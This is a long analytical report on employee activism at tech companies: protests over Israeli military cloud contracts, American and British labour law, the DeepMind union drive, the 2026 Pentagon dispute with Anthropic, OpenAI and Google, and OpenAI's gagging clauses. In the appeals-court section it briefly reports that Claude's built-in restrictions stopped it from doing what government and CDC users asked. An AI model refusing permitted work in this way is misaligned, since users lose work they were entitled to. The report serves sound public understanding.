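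Microsoft is also strengthening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts, and employees can now report suspected misuse of its technology anonymously through a channel called Trusted Technology Review. The channel could alert managers to a problem before the press reports it, but management still decides what to do, and on the five-step scale the channel is a written policy. The campaign considers all this inadequate and disrupted Microsoft's annual Build conference for a third year in June 2026, according to The Arab Daily News' *NO AZURE FOR APARTHEID* (2026).

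### Why the results differed

The two campaigns had similar demands and tactics, and both companies dismissed the people who led the occupations. The contracts differed much more.

| | Google and Project Nimbus | Microsoft and Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of contract | Dedicated government contract | Standard commercial terms |
| Power to cut off a user | Reportedly given up | Kept |
| Evidence of a specific breach | None that Google has accepted | Detailed, and partly supported by Microsoft's review |
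| Employees dismissed over protests | About 50 | At least nine |
| Result | Contract continues | One unit lost some services, and other business continues |

The Guardian and its partners reported in October 2025 that the Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. An Israeli finance ministry lawyer said in 2021 that the contract would prevent the companies from shutting down services under boycott pressure. Google says Nimbus customers must follow its terms. If the report is accurate, Google would have few ways to enforce those terms without breaking the contract.

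A leak like the one at Microsoft might therefore have achieved much less at Google. Staff would have had to persuade Google to break a $1.2 billion contract and face any penalties that followed, and proof of misuse would not have given the company an easy way to end the contract.

Microsoft could also make a small concession, cutting off particular services to Unit 8200 while keeping the rest of the relationship. The group No Azure for Apartheid had wanted much more, but a campaign aimed only at Unit 8200 could have claimed a nearly complete victory. Employees could hardly have made such a precise demand before the investigation, however, because they did not know what the unit was storing.

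### The employers' case for discipline

Google's head of security told staff that protesters had taken over offices in April 2024, defaced property, stopped colleagues from working and made some of them feel threatened. Chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that Google "is a business" and not a place to disrupt co-workers or "debate politics". The protesters said they had been peaceful. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the people who occupied his office had kept others out and hidden phones there as crude listening devices.

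Few employers would tolerate employees occupying an executive's office, whatever the cause. Colleagues who disagree with the protesters, including some with family in Israel, also have a right to work without intimidation. Nobody elected the protesters to speak for the staff, and by Google's count only about 50 people took part in the sit-ins, at a company whose parent employed around 180,000.

Companies also worry about their customers. A hospital or government that keeps its records on Azure needs to know that Microsoft will not read them, or switch off the service because some employees dislike the customer's politics. A company can defend a published rule, applied after an investigation, to other customers much more easily than a concession to a sit-in. Smith's memo therefore stressed both the ban on mass surveillance and the promise not to look at customers' content, and Microsoft's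 later summary listed "predictability for our customers" among the aims of its new procedures.

These arguments justify removing people from a private office better than they justify blocking emails that mention Gaza or withholding contracts from staff. An employee who asks what a contract allows does not threaten anyone's safety. Restricting such questions may even cause more disruption, since people who cannot get an answer through ordinary channels have more reason to interrupt a conference.

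### What American law protects

Most American employees work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Protesters rely mainly on Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. It does not cover supervisors, so most directors and vice presidents who sign open letters do so without its protection.

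Section 7 clearly protected the 2018 walkout, because sexual harassment and forced arbitration affect the people who work at Google. It less clearly protects protests over the ethics of a product. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the Supreme Court held that employees may campaign on issues beyond their own workplace, but that they lose protection when the connection to their interests as employees becomes too weak. In 2004 the labour board ruled on similar grounds that the law did not protect two nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had acted out of concern for the residents and not over their own working conditions.

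An engineer who objects to a military contract because of its effect on people in Gaza is in much the same position as those nurses. Employees have a stronger argument if they object to their own work, for example if Google moved them to a weapons project without telling them. The employees who occupied Google's offices had also complained about the treatment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues, which is plainly a working condition. Neither the board nor the Supreme Court has settled how far Section 7 protects a protest that combines objections to a contract's effect on outsiders with complaints about working conditions.

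Employees who publicly criticise their employer's product also risk dismissal. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians for disloyalty after they handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. Employees who criticise a contract therefore improve their legal position if they explain how it affects their own work.

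Employees who protest for a protected cause can still lose legal protection because of their tactics. The Supreme Court decided in 1939 that an employer could dismiss strikers who had seized its factory. The board has sometimes protected short, peaceful stoppages on the employer's premises after weighing how long they lasted and how much they disrupted. A ten-hour occupation of an executive's office is unlikely to qualify. If Google did dismiss people who had only stopped to talk, they would have a much better case.

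Even a strong case can take years. After Google dismissed the activists in November 2019, the board's lawyers issued a complaint in December 2020, and a hearing did not open until August 2021. The usual remedy is reinstatement with back pay and no fine, which is small compared with what a large company may gain by removing an organiser at the critical moment. For most of 2025, the board also had too few members to decide cases, after President Trump dismissed a member.

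Employers can also try to change the law. Google's lawyers urged the National Labor Relations Board to overturn a rule that let employees use company email to organise, according to filings that Bloomberg obtained in 2019. Google said it was defending itself in a particular case and was not lobbying. The board overturned the rule in December 2019.

Employees in the United States can form a union without majority support, as several hundred Google workers did in 2021 with the Alphabet Workers Union, but their employer does not have to bargain with it.

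### The union drive at Google DeepMind

DeepMind employees in London began to organise after Alphabet dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). They object mainly to the company's agreements with the American and Israeli militaries and want it to withdraw from them. Particle News' *Google DeepMind staff in UK vote to unionize over military AI deals* lists their other demands:

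- the return of the dropped pledge
- an independent ethics body
- a right to refuse work on moral grounds
- talks over automation that could affect jobs.

In May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Only members voted, so the result is weak evidence of what other staff wanted. On 20 May Google refused to recognise the union and its partner, Unite, voluntarily, but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service. This opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

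The talks failed. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union complained that Google had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while the company said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides disputes over union recognition. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google has also let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices under a new legal right of access.

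#### How recognition works in Britain

A union that an employer refuses to recognise can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee for recognition under a 1992 law that Parliament amended in 2025 (*Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1*). The committee first decides whether the application can go ahead, and most do, according to its *CAC Annual Report 2024 25*. The committee then invites the two sides to agree on the bargaining unit, the group of employees the union would represent. If the union's support is still in question, those employees vote. WIRED puts the DeepMind unit at roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to the union, puts it at 1,200.

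Before the 2025 reform, a union needed a majority of those voting and the support of at least 40% of the whole unit. In a unit of 1,000, that meant at least 400 votes in favour. Steinhorn says a simple majority would decide the coming DeepMind vote, so if 600 people voted, 301 votes would be enough. The organisers still hope for a turnout above half, since a union that wins with few votes would have little authority in negotiations.

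Winning recognition would not by itself give staff a say over military contracts. British law obliges an employer to negotiate with a recognised union only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to discuss more. Steinhorn reports that Google's managers are relying on this limit. In their petition to Google's British staff, the unions ask for bargaining on "Pay, Hours & Holidays" (Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*). Recognition could still help indirectly, because representatives would meet managers regularly and could use a dispute over pay to press for an agreement on other matters.

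Organisers have also mentioned research strikes, in which staff would stop work on core AI products, according to Particle News. British law protects a union from being sued over a strike only if the dispute relates wholly or mainly to employment matters such as terms and conditions or the allocation of work. In 1977 broadcasting staff threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid, and the Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. One of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

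DeepMind staff want a right to refuse work, which is close to the clause Denning described. A strike for that right would stand a better chance in court than a strike to make Google cancel Nimbus, but it would still be risky. In 1982 a judge in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment simply by demanding a new contract term.

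The staff's practical leverage may be stronger than their legal position. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that the company worries about losing researchers and has not laid anyone off in years, and that they wanted to unionise before it could claim that automation had made them replaceable. Google would also lose less by giving individuals a right to refuse work than by cancelling a contract, since it could give the work to someone else. Of the staff's demands, Google is therefore most likely to grant this one, though it might leave the company's military work almost unchanged.

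By 1 December the vote was still expected "soon". Recognition cases can take a long time and can fail. The Communication Workers Union applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and just over a year later the Central Arbitration Committee declared that the union was not entitled to it (*Recognition Decision*, 2026).

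## The 2026 dispute over military use of frontier models

Between autumn 2025 and April 2026, the Pentagon asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the right to use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded it as a supplier. OpenAI signed, then amended its contract after a public backlash. Google signed on terms that lawyers consider looser than OpenAI's. Employees of all three companies took part in the dispute. Because the customer and the demand were the same each time, comparing the three outcomes provides some evidence of how much staff could affect. The outcomes are not independent, though, since OpenAI and Google could both see what was happening to Anthropic.

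### Anthropic's refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest public account of the dispute that followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails from both sides.

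In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Companies had 180 days to accept. In the memo, quoted in *When the court said Orwellian*, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend.

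Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei in person, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it still refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential.

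Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded the company from supplying national security systems.

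### Two courts and two answers

The Pentagon had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. By May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), conflicting provisional rulings had left the company unable to take new defence contracts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The law at issue there concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. The Pentagon's whole written case was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that once the military has a model, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type into it. Government lawyers then conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings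 are opaque. Their only remaining argument was that they could not trust the company, and Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, voting two to one to uphold the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term,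 not because of its opinions on AI regulation.

Lin had been less impressed by this kind of evidence. The refusals in the California record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

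Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the military was replacing Claude more slowly than planned. The 180-day deadline that officials set in early March ran out at the start of September, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the transfer was still under way.

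The litigation matters a good deal to employees at other companies. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic told the Washington court the designation threatened contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million. Under the decision rule set out earlier, the penalty for refusing may have been several times the value of the work. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its rehearing petition, argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If the full court agrees, staff elsewhere will find it easier to ask their employers to refuse such demands.

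### Who held the line at Anthropic

The record of the negotiations suggests that Anthropic's leaders drove its position. Amodei himself argued for the two limits from December on, and the company said that dropping them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Lin's chronology of the talks includes executives and officials but no petition or threat from Anthropic's employees. Employees may still have influenced the decision without visible action, if leaders expected many of them to quit over a concession.

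Amodei was also closer to settling than the public quarrel suggested. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The same day, The Information published a memo that Amodei had sent to employees on 27 February, in which he dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. No agreement followed. An Anthropic employee presumably leaked the memo and may have unintentionally helped to end the talks, but nobody has established why they failed, and Michael had written that he was running out of time. Government lawyers later cited the memo against the company.

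Relations improved in April, when Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Amodei had what the company called productive talks at the White House on 17 April, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. Curi reported in October that Anthropic researchers had "complicated" the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the clash.

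If that is right, Anthropic's researchers stopped their own management from compromising, which employees rarely achieve. But the report does not identify the researchers or explain what they did, and management could have had its own reasons for encouraging the story, since a negotiator who can say "my researchers would never accept that" is in a stronger position than one who is free to agree. The safest reading for now is that leaders set the two red lines and staff later made them harder to move.

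### OpenAI's deal and its amendments

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon on 27 February. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's red lines, so the timing looked bad, and some customers began to boycott ChatGPT.

The first version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allowed all lawful uses. It barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. This adds little to the existing rules, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. On 2 March Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced two changes. The amended contract would forbid intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance based on personal data bought from brokers. It would also require a separate contract modification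 before defence intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could use the system.

The clause about purchased data is an improvement because it covers a practice that an "any lawful use" clause would otherwise permit. The word "intentional" leaves a gap, since an analyst looking for foreign targets may collect data on many Americans without intending to. Altman's changes did not address autonomous weapons.

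Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned on 7 March. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). She resigned five days after the contract was amended, so her resignation cannot have caused the amendments, and no further change to the contract is known to have followed it.

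Staff dissent, the customer boycott and ridicule from competitors all reached Altman over the same weekend, so it is impossible to say exactly how much each contributed to the amendments. I would guess that customers mattered more than employees, though the evidence is slight. OpenAI fixed the terms on surveillance of Americans, and ChatGPT's customers are ordinary people, many of them American, who worry about being spied on. Employees had objected at least as strongly to autonomous weapons.

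### Turner's campaign inside Google

The best-documented attempt to influence one of these contracts from inside a company took place at Google. Nearly all of the documentation comes from Alex Turner, who led the attempt, and most of the managers he criticises have not given their version. The New York Times independently reported some of the events, including a petition he organised.

Turner recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he at first wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the federal immigration agencies whose officers had shot two people dead in Minneapolis in January. The ultimatum to Anthropic in late February persuaded him that a Pentagon contract at Google was the more urgent problem. He posted about it in a DeepMind discussion channel, where more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. Google discouraged organising in large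 channels, so he noted who had reacted and approached them privately.

About 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division signed Turner's petition within a day or two. He addressed it to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, rather than to the chief executive. Dean had already spoken out against mass surveillance and signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, so the petition was meant to show him that colleagues would back him. Turner now regrets limiting the surveillance demand to Americans, which he did to match Anthropic's position. He later decided that he had given up part of what he wanted before negotiations had started.

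He also looked for allies outside. At an AI ethics conference in Paris that week, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, agreed on stage to seek a statement supporting Anthropic and promised a poll of the host association's members. Turner says neither ever appeared.

#### The amicus brief

On 9 March, within hours of Anthropic's lawsuits, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court. The employees wrote in a personal capacity, and Google itself filed nothing. They argued that punishing a leading American developer would damage the country's competitiveness in AI. Turner says he recruited eight of the 18 signers from DeepMind and persuaded Dean to join them.

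The brief probably did not affect the judges. Lin's ruling rests mainly on the government's own words and emails, and retired military officers, trade associations and 149 former judges had also filed briefs in the Washington case. The brief had more effect on the Pentagon, adding to its fear, reported by the New York Times that month, that Google might back out as it had over Maven.

That was the campaign's most tangible result, and it may have both helped and hurt its cause. A buyer who fears that a supplier will back out can go elsewhere, as Turner hoped, or insist on tighter terms. The contract Google eventually signed gave the company no veto and required it to adjust its safety filters on request. A customer worried about another Maven would want those terms, but whether the Pentagon asked for them for that reason is unknown.

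#### The proposal and the contract

Turner used some of his annual leave to write a 25-page counteroffer that Google could put to the Pentagon. It would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and profiling people without specific grounds for suspicion, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed each by up to ten days. Google's leaders could have overruled it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would have disclosed that they had done so. Turner also included clauses he expected to lose in negotiation.

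The design was clever because it required little formal power and relied on executives' reluctance to overrule their own experts in front of their employees. It depended heavily on Dean, who would have appointed the reviewers. Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March. Dean did not take up the idea of leading the body, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private.

On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to two senior policy staff. Their juniors liked it but said a reply would take months. Turner told the senior staff there might not be that much time and offered to fly to London to answer questions. Throughout March, he says, other managers had assured him that Google would never accept an "any lawful use" deal.

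In late April, Turner was one of more than 600 people who signed the letter against all classified work, although he thought it drew the line in the wrong place. Google signed the contract the day the letter arrived and later told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military, according to Nolan.

Turner infers from the contract that Dean never threatened to leave, because a threat from someone so important should have won at least one binding clause. That is plausible but not certain. The Pentagon was insisting on the same language from everyone, and Turner thinks it would have rejected his proposal. Google's realistic alternative was probably no contract, and its leaders might have accepted even Dean's resignation to avoid Anthropic's fate.

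#### The resignations afterwards

Turner left on 9 June without another job. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through electrical grids, and came to object to Google's contracts with the Israeli and American militaries. Biddle reports that Liguori began a one-woman work stoppage the day after the April deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October with a letter urging colleagues to "stay human".

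Few people are known to have resigned over the contract, and they left one at a time over about six months, so Google could replace each person before the next one left. Nobody is known to have warned managers beforehand that they would quit over a particular term.

### The three sets of terms

OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and Google's terms are known from press reports. The comparison below could change if more of either document comes out.

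| | Terms Anthropic wanted | OpenAI's contract as amended | Google's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | Any lawful use, with added limits | Any lawful use |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Human control where law or policy already requires it | "Should not be used for" weapons without appropriate human oversight |
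| Safety filters | No known duty to loosen them | No known duty to loosen them | Google must help adjust them on request |

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not.

More staff activism did not go with stronger limits. Google's employees wrote a petition, a second letter and the most detailed counterproposal, and supplied most of the signatures on the joint letter, but their company got the weakest terms. Anthropic's employees did the least in public before their company refused. The chief executive's existing beliefs explain Anthropic's position better than anything its staff did, and public anger explains OpenAI's amendments. Google signed two months later, when much of the public had stopped paying attention and five weeks after newspapers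 reported the Pentagon's doubts. Its employees may have delayed the contract by a few weeks, but there is no sign that they improved it.

### Why the joint letter did not bind employers

"We Will Not Be Divided", the joint letter from Google and OpenAI staff, had just over 200 signatures by Axios's count on the evening of 26 February, about a day before OpenAI signed its military agreement. By 10 March it had nearly 900. The organisers, who verified signers but let them stay anonymous, said they had no ties to any AI company or political group.

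OpenAI's staff were more willing to sign than Google's, at least at first. The first 40 or so OpenAI signatories made up at least 0.4% of a workforce of fewer than 10,000, while Google's 160 made up about 0.08% of the nearly 200,000 employees of its parent company, Alphabet. Most Alphabet employees don't work on AI, however, so the gap among researchers was probably smaller.

The letter asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" against the Pentagon's demands. It assumed that the companies faced a problem of trust, in which each would refuse if it could be sure the other would too. In that situation, knowing each other's positions is enough to make it safe for them to refuse together.

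OpenAI's behaviour suggests that the companies were in a different situation, one in which a company gains by signing whether or not its competitors do. Amodei had announced his refusal a day earlier, so OpenAI knew Anthropic's position when it signed. Anthropic's refusal even made signing more attractive, because the Pentagon needed a replacement. In this situation, telling a company more about its competitors doesn't change its decision, so somebody has to make signing less attractive.

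The signers told their leaders what they wanted but did not say what they would do if the leaders refused. Executives also could not easily have made the pact the letter asked for, because an agreement among competitors to reject a customer's terms can break antitrust law. Each company would have had to refuse on its own and hope the others did too.

The amicus brief had about a thirtieth as many signers as the February letter, but it was the brief that reportedly worried the Pentagon. Its signers gave their names, and one was Google's chief scientist. The letter was better at showing employees that they were not alone, and signing it probably made it easier for some of them to sign the April letter to Google's management.

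### Who should decide lawful military use

When Hegseth announced the designation, he wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The appeals court's majority similarly wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance competing risks. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, makes the case more carefully. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold a critical technology or set conditions on its use creates an operational risk even if it means no harm.

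The most serious objection to everything staff did in the dispute is that voters lose important control over defense if engineers can decide which lawful weapons an elected government may have. This objection applies more to staff than to executives, because a chief executive answers to a board, while nobody chose the 900 signers. The signers are unusually well paid, mostly live in a few cities and include people who cannot vote in the United States. People who are pleased to see the signers obstruct this administration might object if the signers refused to help a government they disliked less defend an ally under attack.

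The government's best evidence is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting, where he says Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon could call the company in real time to seek an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander should not have to call a supplier during an attack. A flat prohibition is easier to defend because the government knows in advance what it is buying and can plan around the limits. Axios reported that the government's lawyer also warned the appeals court of a "very real prospect of new red lines". A customer that depends on a product has good reason to fear that its terms will keep changing.

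Defenders of the restrictions reply that "lawful" is a poor guide to what voters have approved when the law is out of date. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Congress has never voted on letting a model profile people from purchased data. This is a good argument about surveillance but a much weaker one about weapons. Turner notes that in 2026 the Pentagon openly asked Congress for more money for autonomous weapons than for the Marine Corps. Elected representatives can therefore debate that programme and refuse to fund it.

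Secrecy also weakens the democratic case, because voters cannot judge uses they never hear about. On a classified network, the executive branch largely decides for itself what is lawful. Turner reminded colleagues that the administration had claimed legal authority for strikes on boats near Venezuela that had killed more than 150 people. Google managers reassured staff that the military would have access to Gemini only through an interface, but Turner suspects that the model runs on isolated government servers, where nobody at Google could see misuse.

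Secrecy also undermines the red lines. Anthropic's two prohibitions were purely contractual, and the company had no way to detect or prevent a breach. This makes it hard to call them a veto over operations, as Hegseth did, but it also limited the protection they offered. Their practical value lay inside the government, where a written ban gives a military lawyer grounds to object and an inspector general something to investigate.

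The most convincing reply is that a seller may decline a sale. Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to one. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that a government that did not trust Claude could stop buying it. The elected representatives in Congress have passed a law for compelling suppliers in an emergency, which Hegseth threatened to use but did not. If he had, he would have had to defend the decision under that law.

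The right to decline a sale justifies one company's refusal better than it justifies the joint refusal the letter sought. As long as OpenAI, Google and xAI are willing to sell, Anthropic's refusal barely limits the government's choices. The letter's signers wanted all the leading developers to refuse together, and if they had succeeded, the Pentagon might have had no comparable model to buy. The companies' refusals would then have come close to the veto Hegseth complained about. An individual resignation does not raise this problem. Liguori's did not prevent the government from doing anything, and an engineer has no democratic duty to keep working on a product she thinks will help to kill people.

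## Staff dissent over catastrophic risk and the pace of development

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Three days later, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying that they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Within two days, Altman returned and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Three years later, he still runs the company. No staff petition for more caution at a frontier developer has achieved a comparable result.

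Lawyers whom OpenAI hired to review Altman's removal concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted him, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, so the signers were not voting against safety. But the letter weakened the main check on the company, a non-profit board that existed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. Any later director who considered removing the chief executive knew that the staff might leave with him.

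The threat to leave worked because employees seemed to risk little by carrying it out. Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee, and employees could see the number of signers rise from about 500 in the morning to more than 700 by the evening. Business Insider later reported that many signers did not really want to work at Microsoft, but the board could not rely on their reluctance. It also had no list of other candidates to replace them, as an employer does when a few students refuse to apply.

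Employees also had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI was about to let them sell shares to investors at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the sale would probably not have gone ahead if the company had collapsed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that staff believed the company would fall apart unless Altman returned at once, and that some were afraid to oppose him. Many were surely also loyal to him, and the board had barely explained why it dismissed him. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter even though he had voted for the dismissal. Nobody can separate these motives, since they all led people to sign. The same motives discouraged employees who wanted OpenAI to slow down.

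### The price of criticising OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees an exit contract with a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign stood to lose equity they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, which he expected to cost him about $1.7 million, some 85% of his family's net worth.

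Vox published the terms on 17 May. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control superhuman AI, had both left that week, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman said that he had not known about the equity clause and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise. It also dropped the clause from its standard paperwork, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

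Staff can claim more of the credit here than in most disputes over contracts. OpenAI gave up the terms six days after the press exposed them, and no regulator or large customer is known to have demanded it. The exposure depended on insiders to leak the paperwork, and at least one had to be free to talk about it. OpenAI also had little to lose by giving way, since the clause earned it nothing and defending it would have put off researchers it wanted to hire. The reversal reached the third step on the five-step scale because a former employee can hold the company to a written release. Anthropic admitted that summer that it had put similar clauses in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them.

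### Four principles and what became of them

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind, one of whom was still there. Six withheld their names. They asked developers to accept four principles:

1. No contract forbids criticism of the company over risks, and the company does not punish such criticism by withholding money a person has earned.
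2. Current and former staff have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. Staff may raise these concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company does not retaliate against someone who publicly discloses confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not help them, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts and most of the risks that worried them were unregulated. For example, a researcher who thought a model could help someone build a biological weapon might have had no illegal act to report.

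In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which affirms that staff may go to regulators and provides an anonymous hotline. No frontier developer is known to have accepted the fourth principle in full. It would let an employee decide when the other channels had failed and which secrets to release, and few companies of any kind would agree to that.

California then wrote part of the letter into law. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has protected some whistleblowers at frontier developers since 1 January 2026. State senator Scott Wiener had proposed similar protections before the letter, in February 2024, as part of SB 1047, a broader safety bill that Newsom vetoed. But Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began largely as a whistleblower measure, and by then the scandal at OpenAI was a well-known example of the problem.

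The AI Act extends the European Union's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. That protection took effect on 2 August 2026.

| Principle | California's SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| No gagging contracts | Bans contracts that block reports of catastrophic risk to officials or managers | Workers cannot sign away the right to report a breach of the law |
| Anonymous channel | Large developers must provide one inside the company | Employers with 50 or more workers need a channel, but each country decides whether it must accept anonymous reports |
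| Public criticism | Not covered | Not covered as such |
| Disclosure after channels fail | Not covered | Protected under conditions, if the matter breaches EU law |

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who trains models. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The European rules come closest to the fourth principle because they let people go public if officials fail to act or the danger is imminent, but they still cover only breaches of the law.

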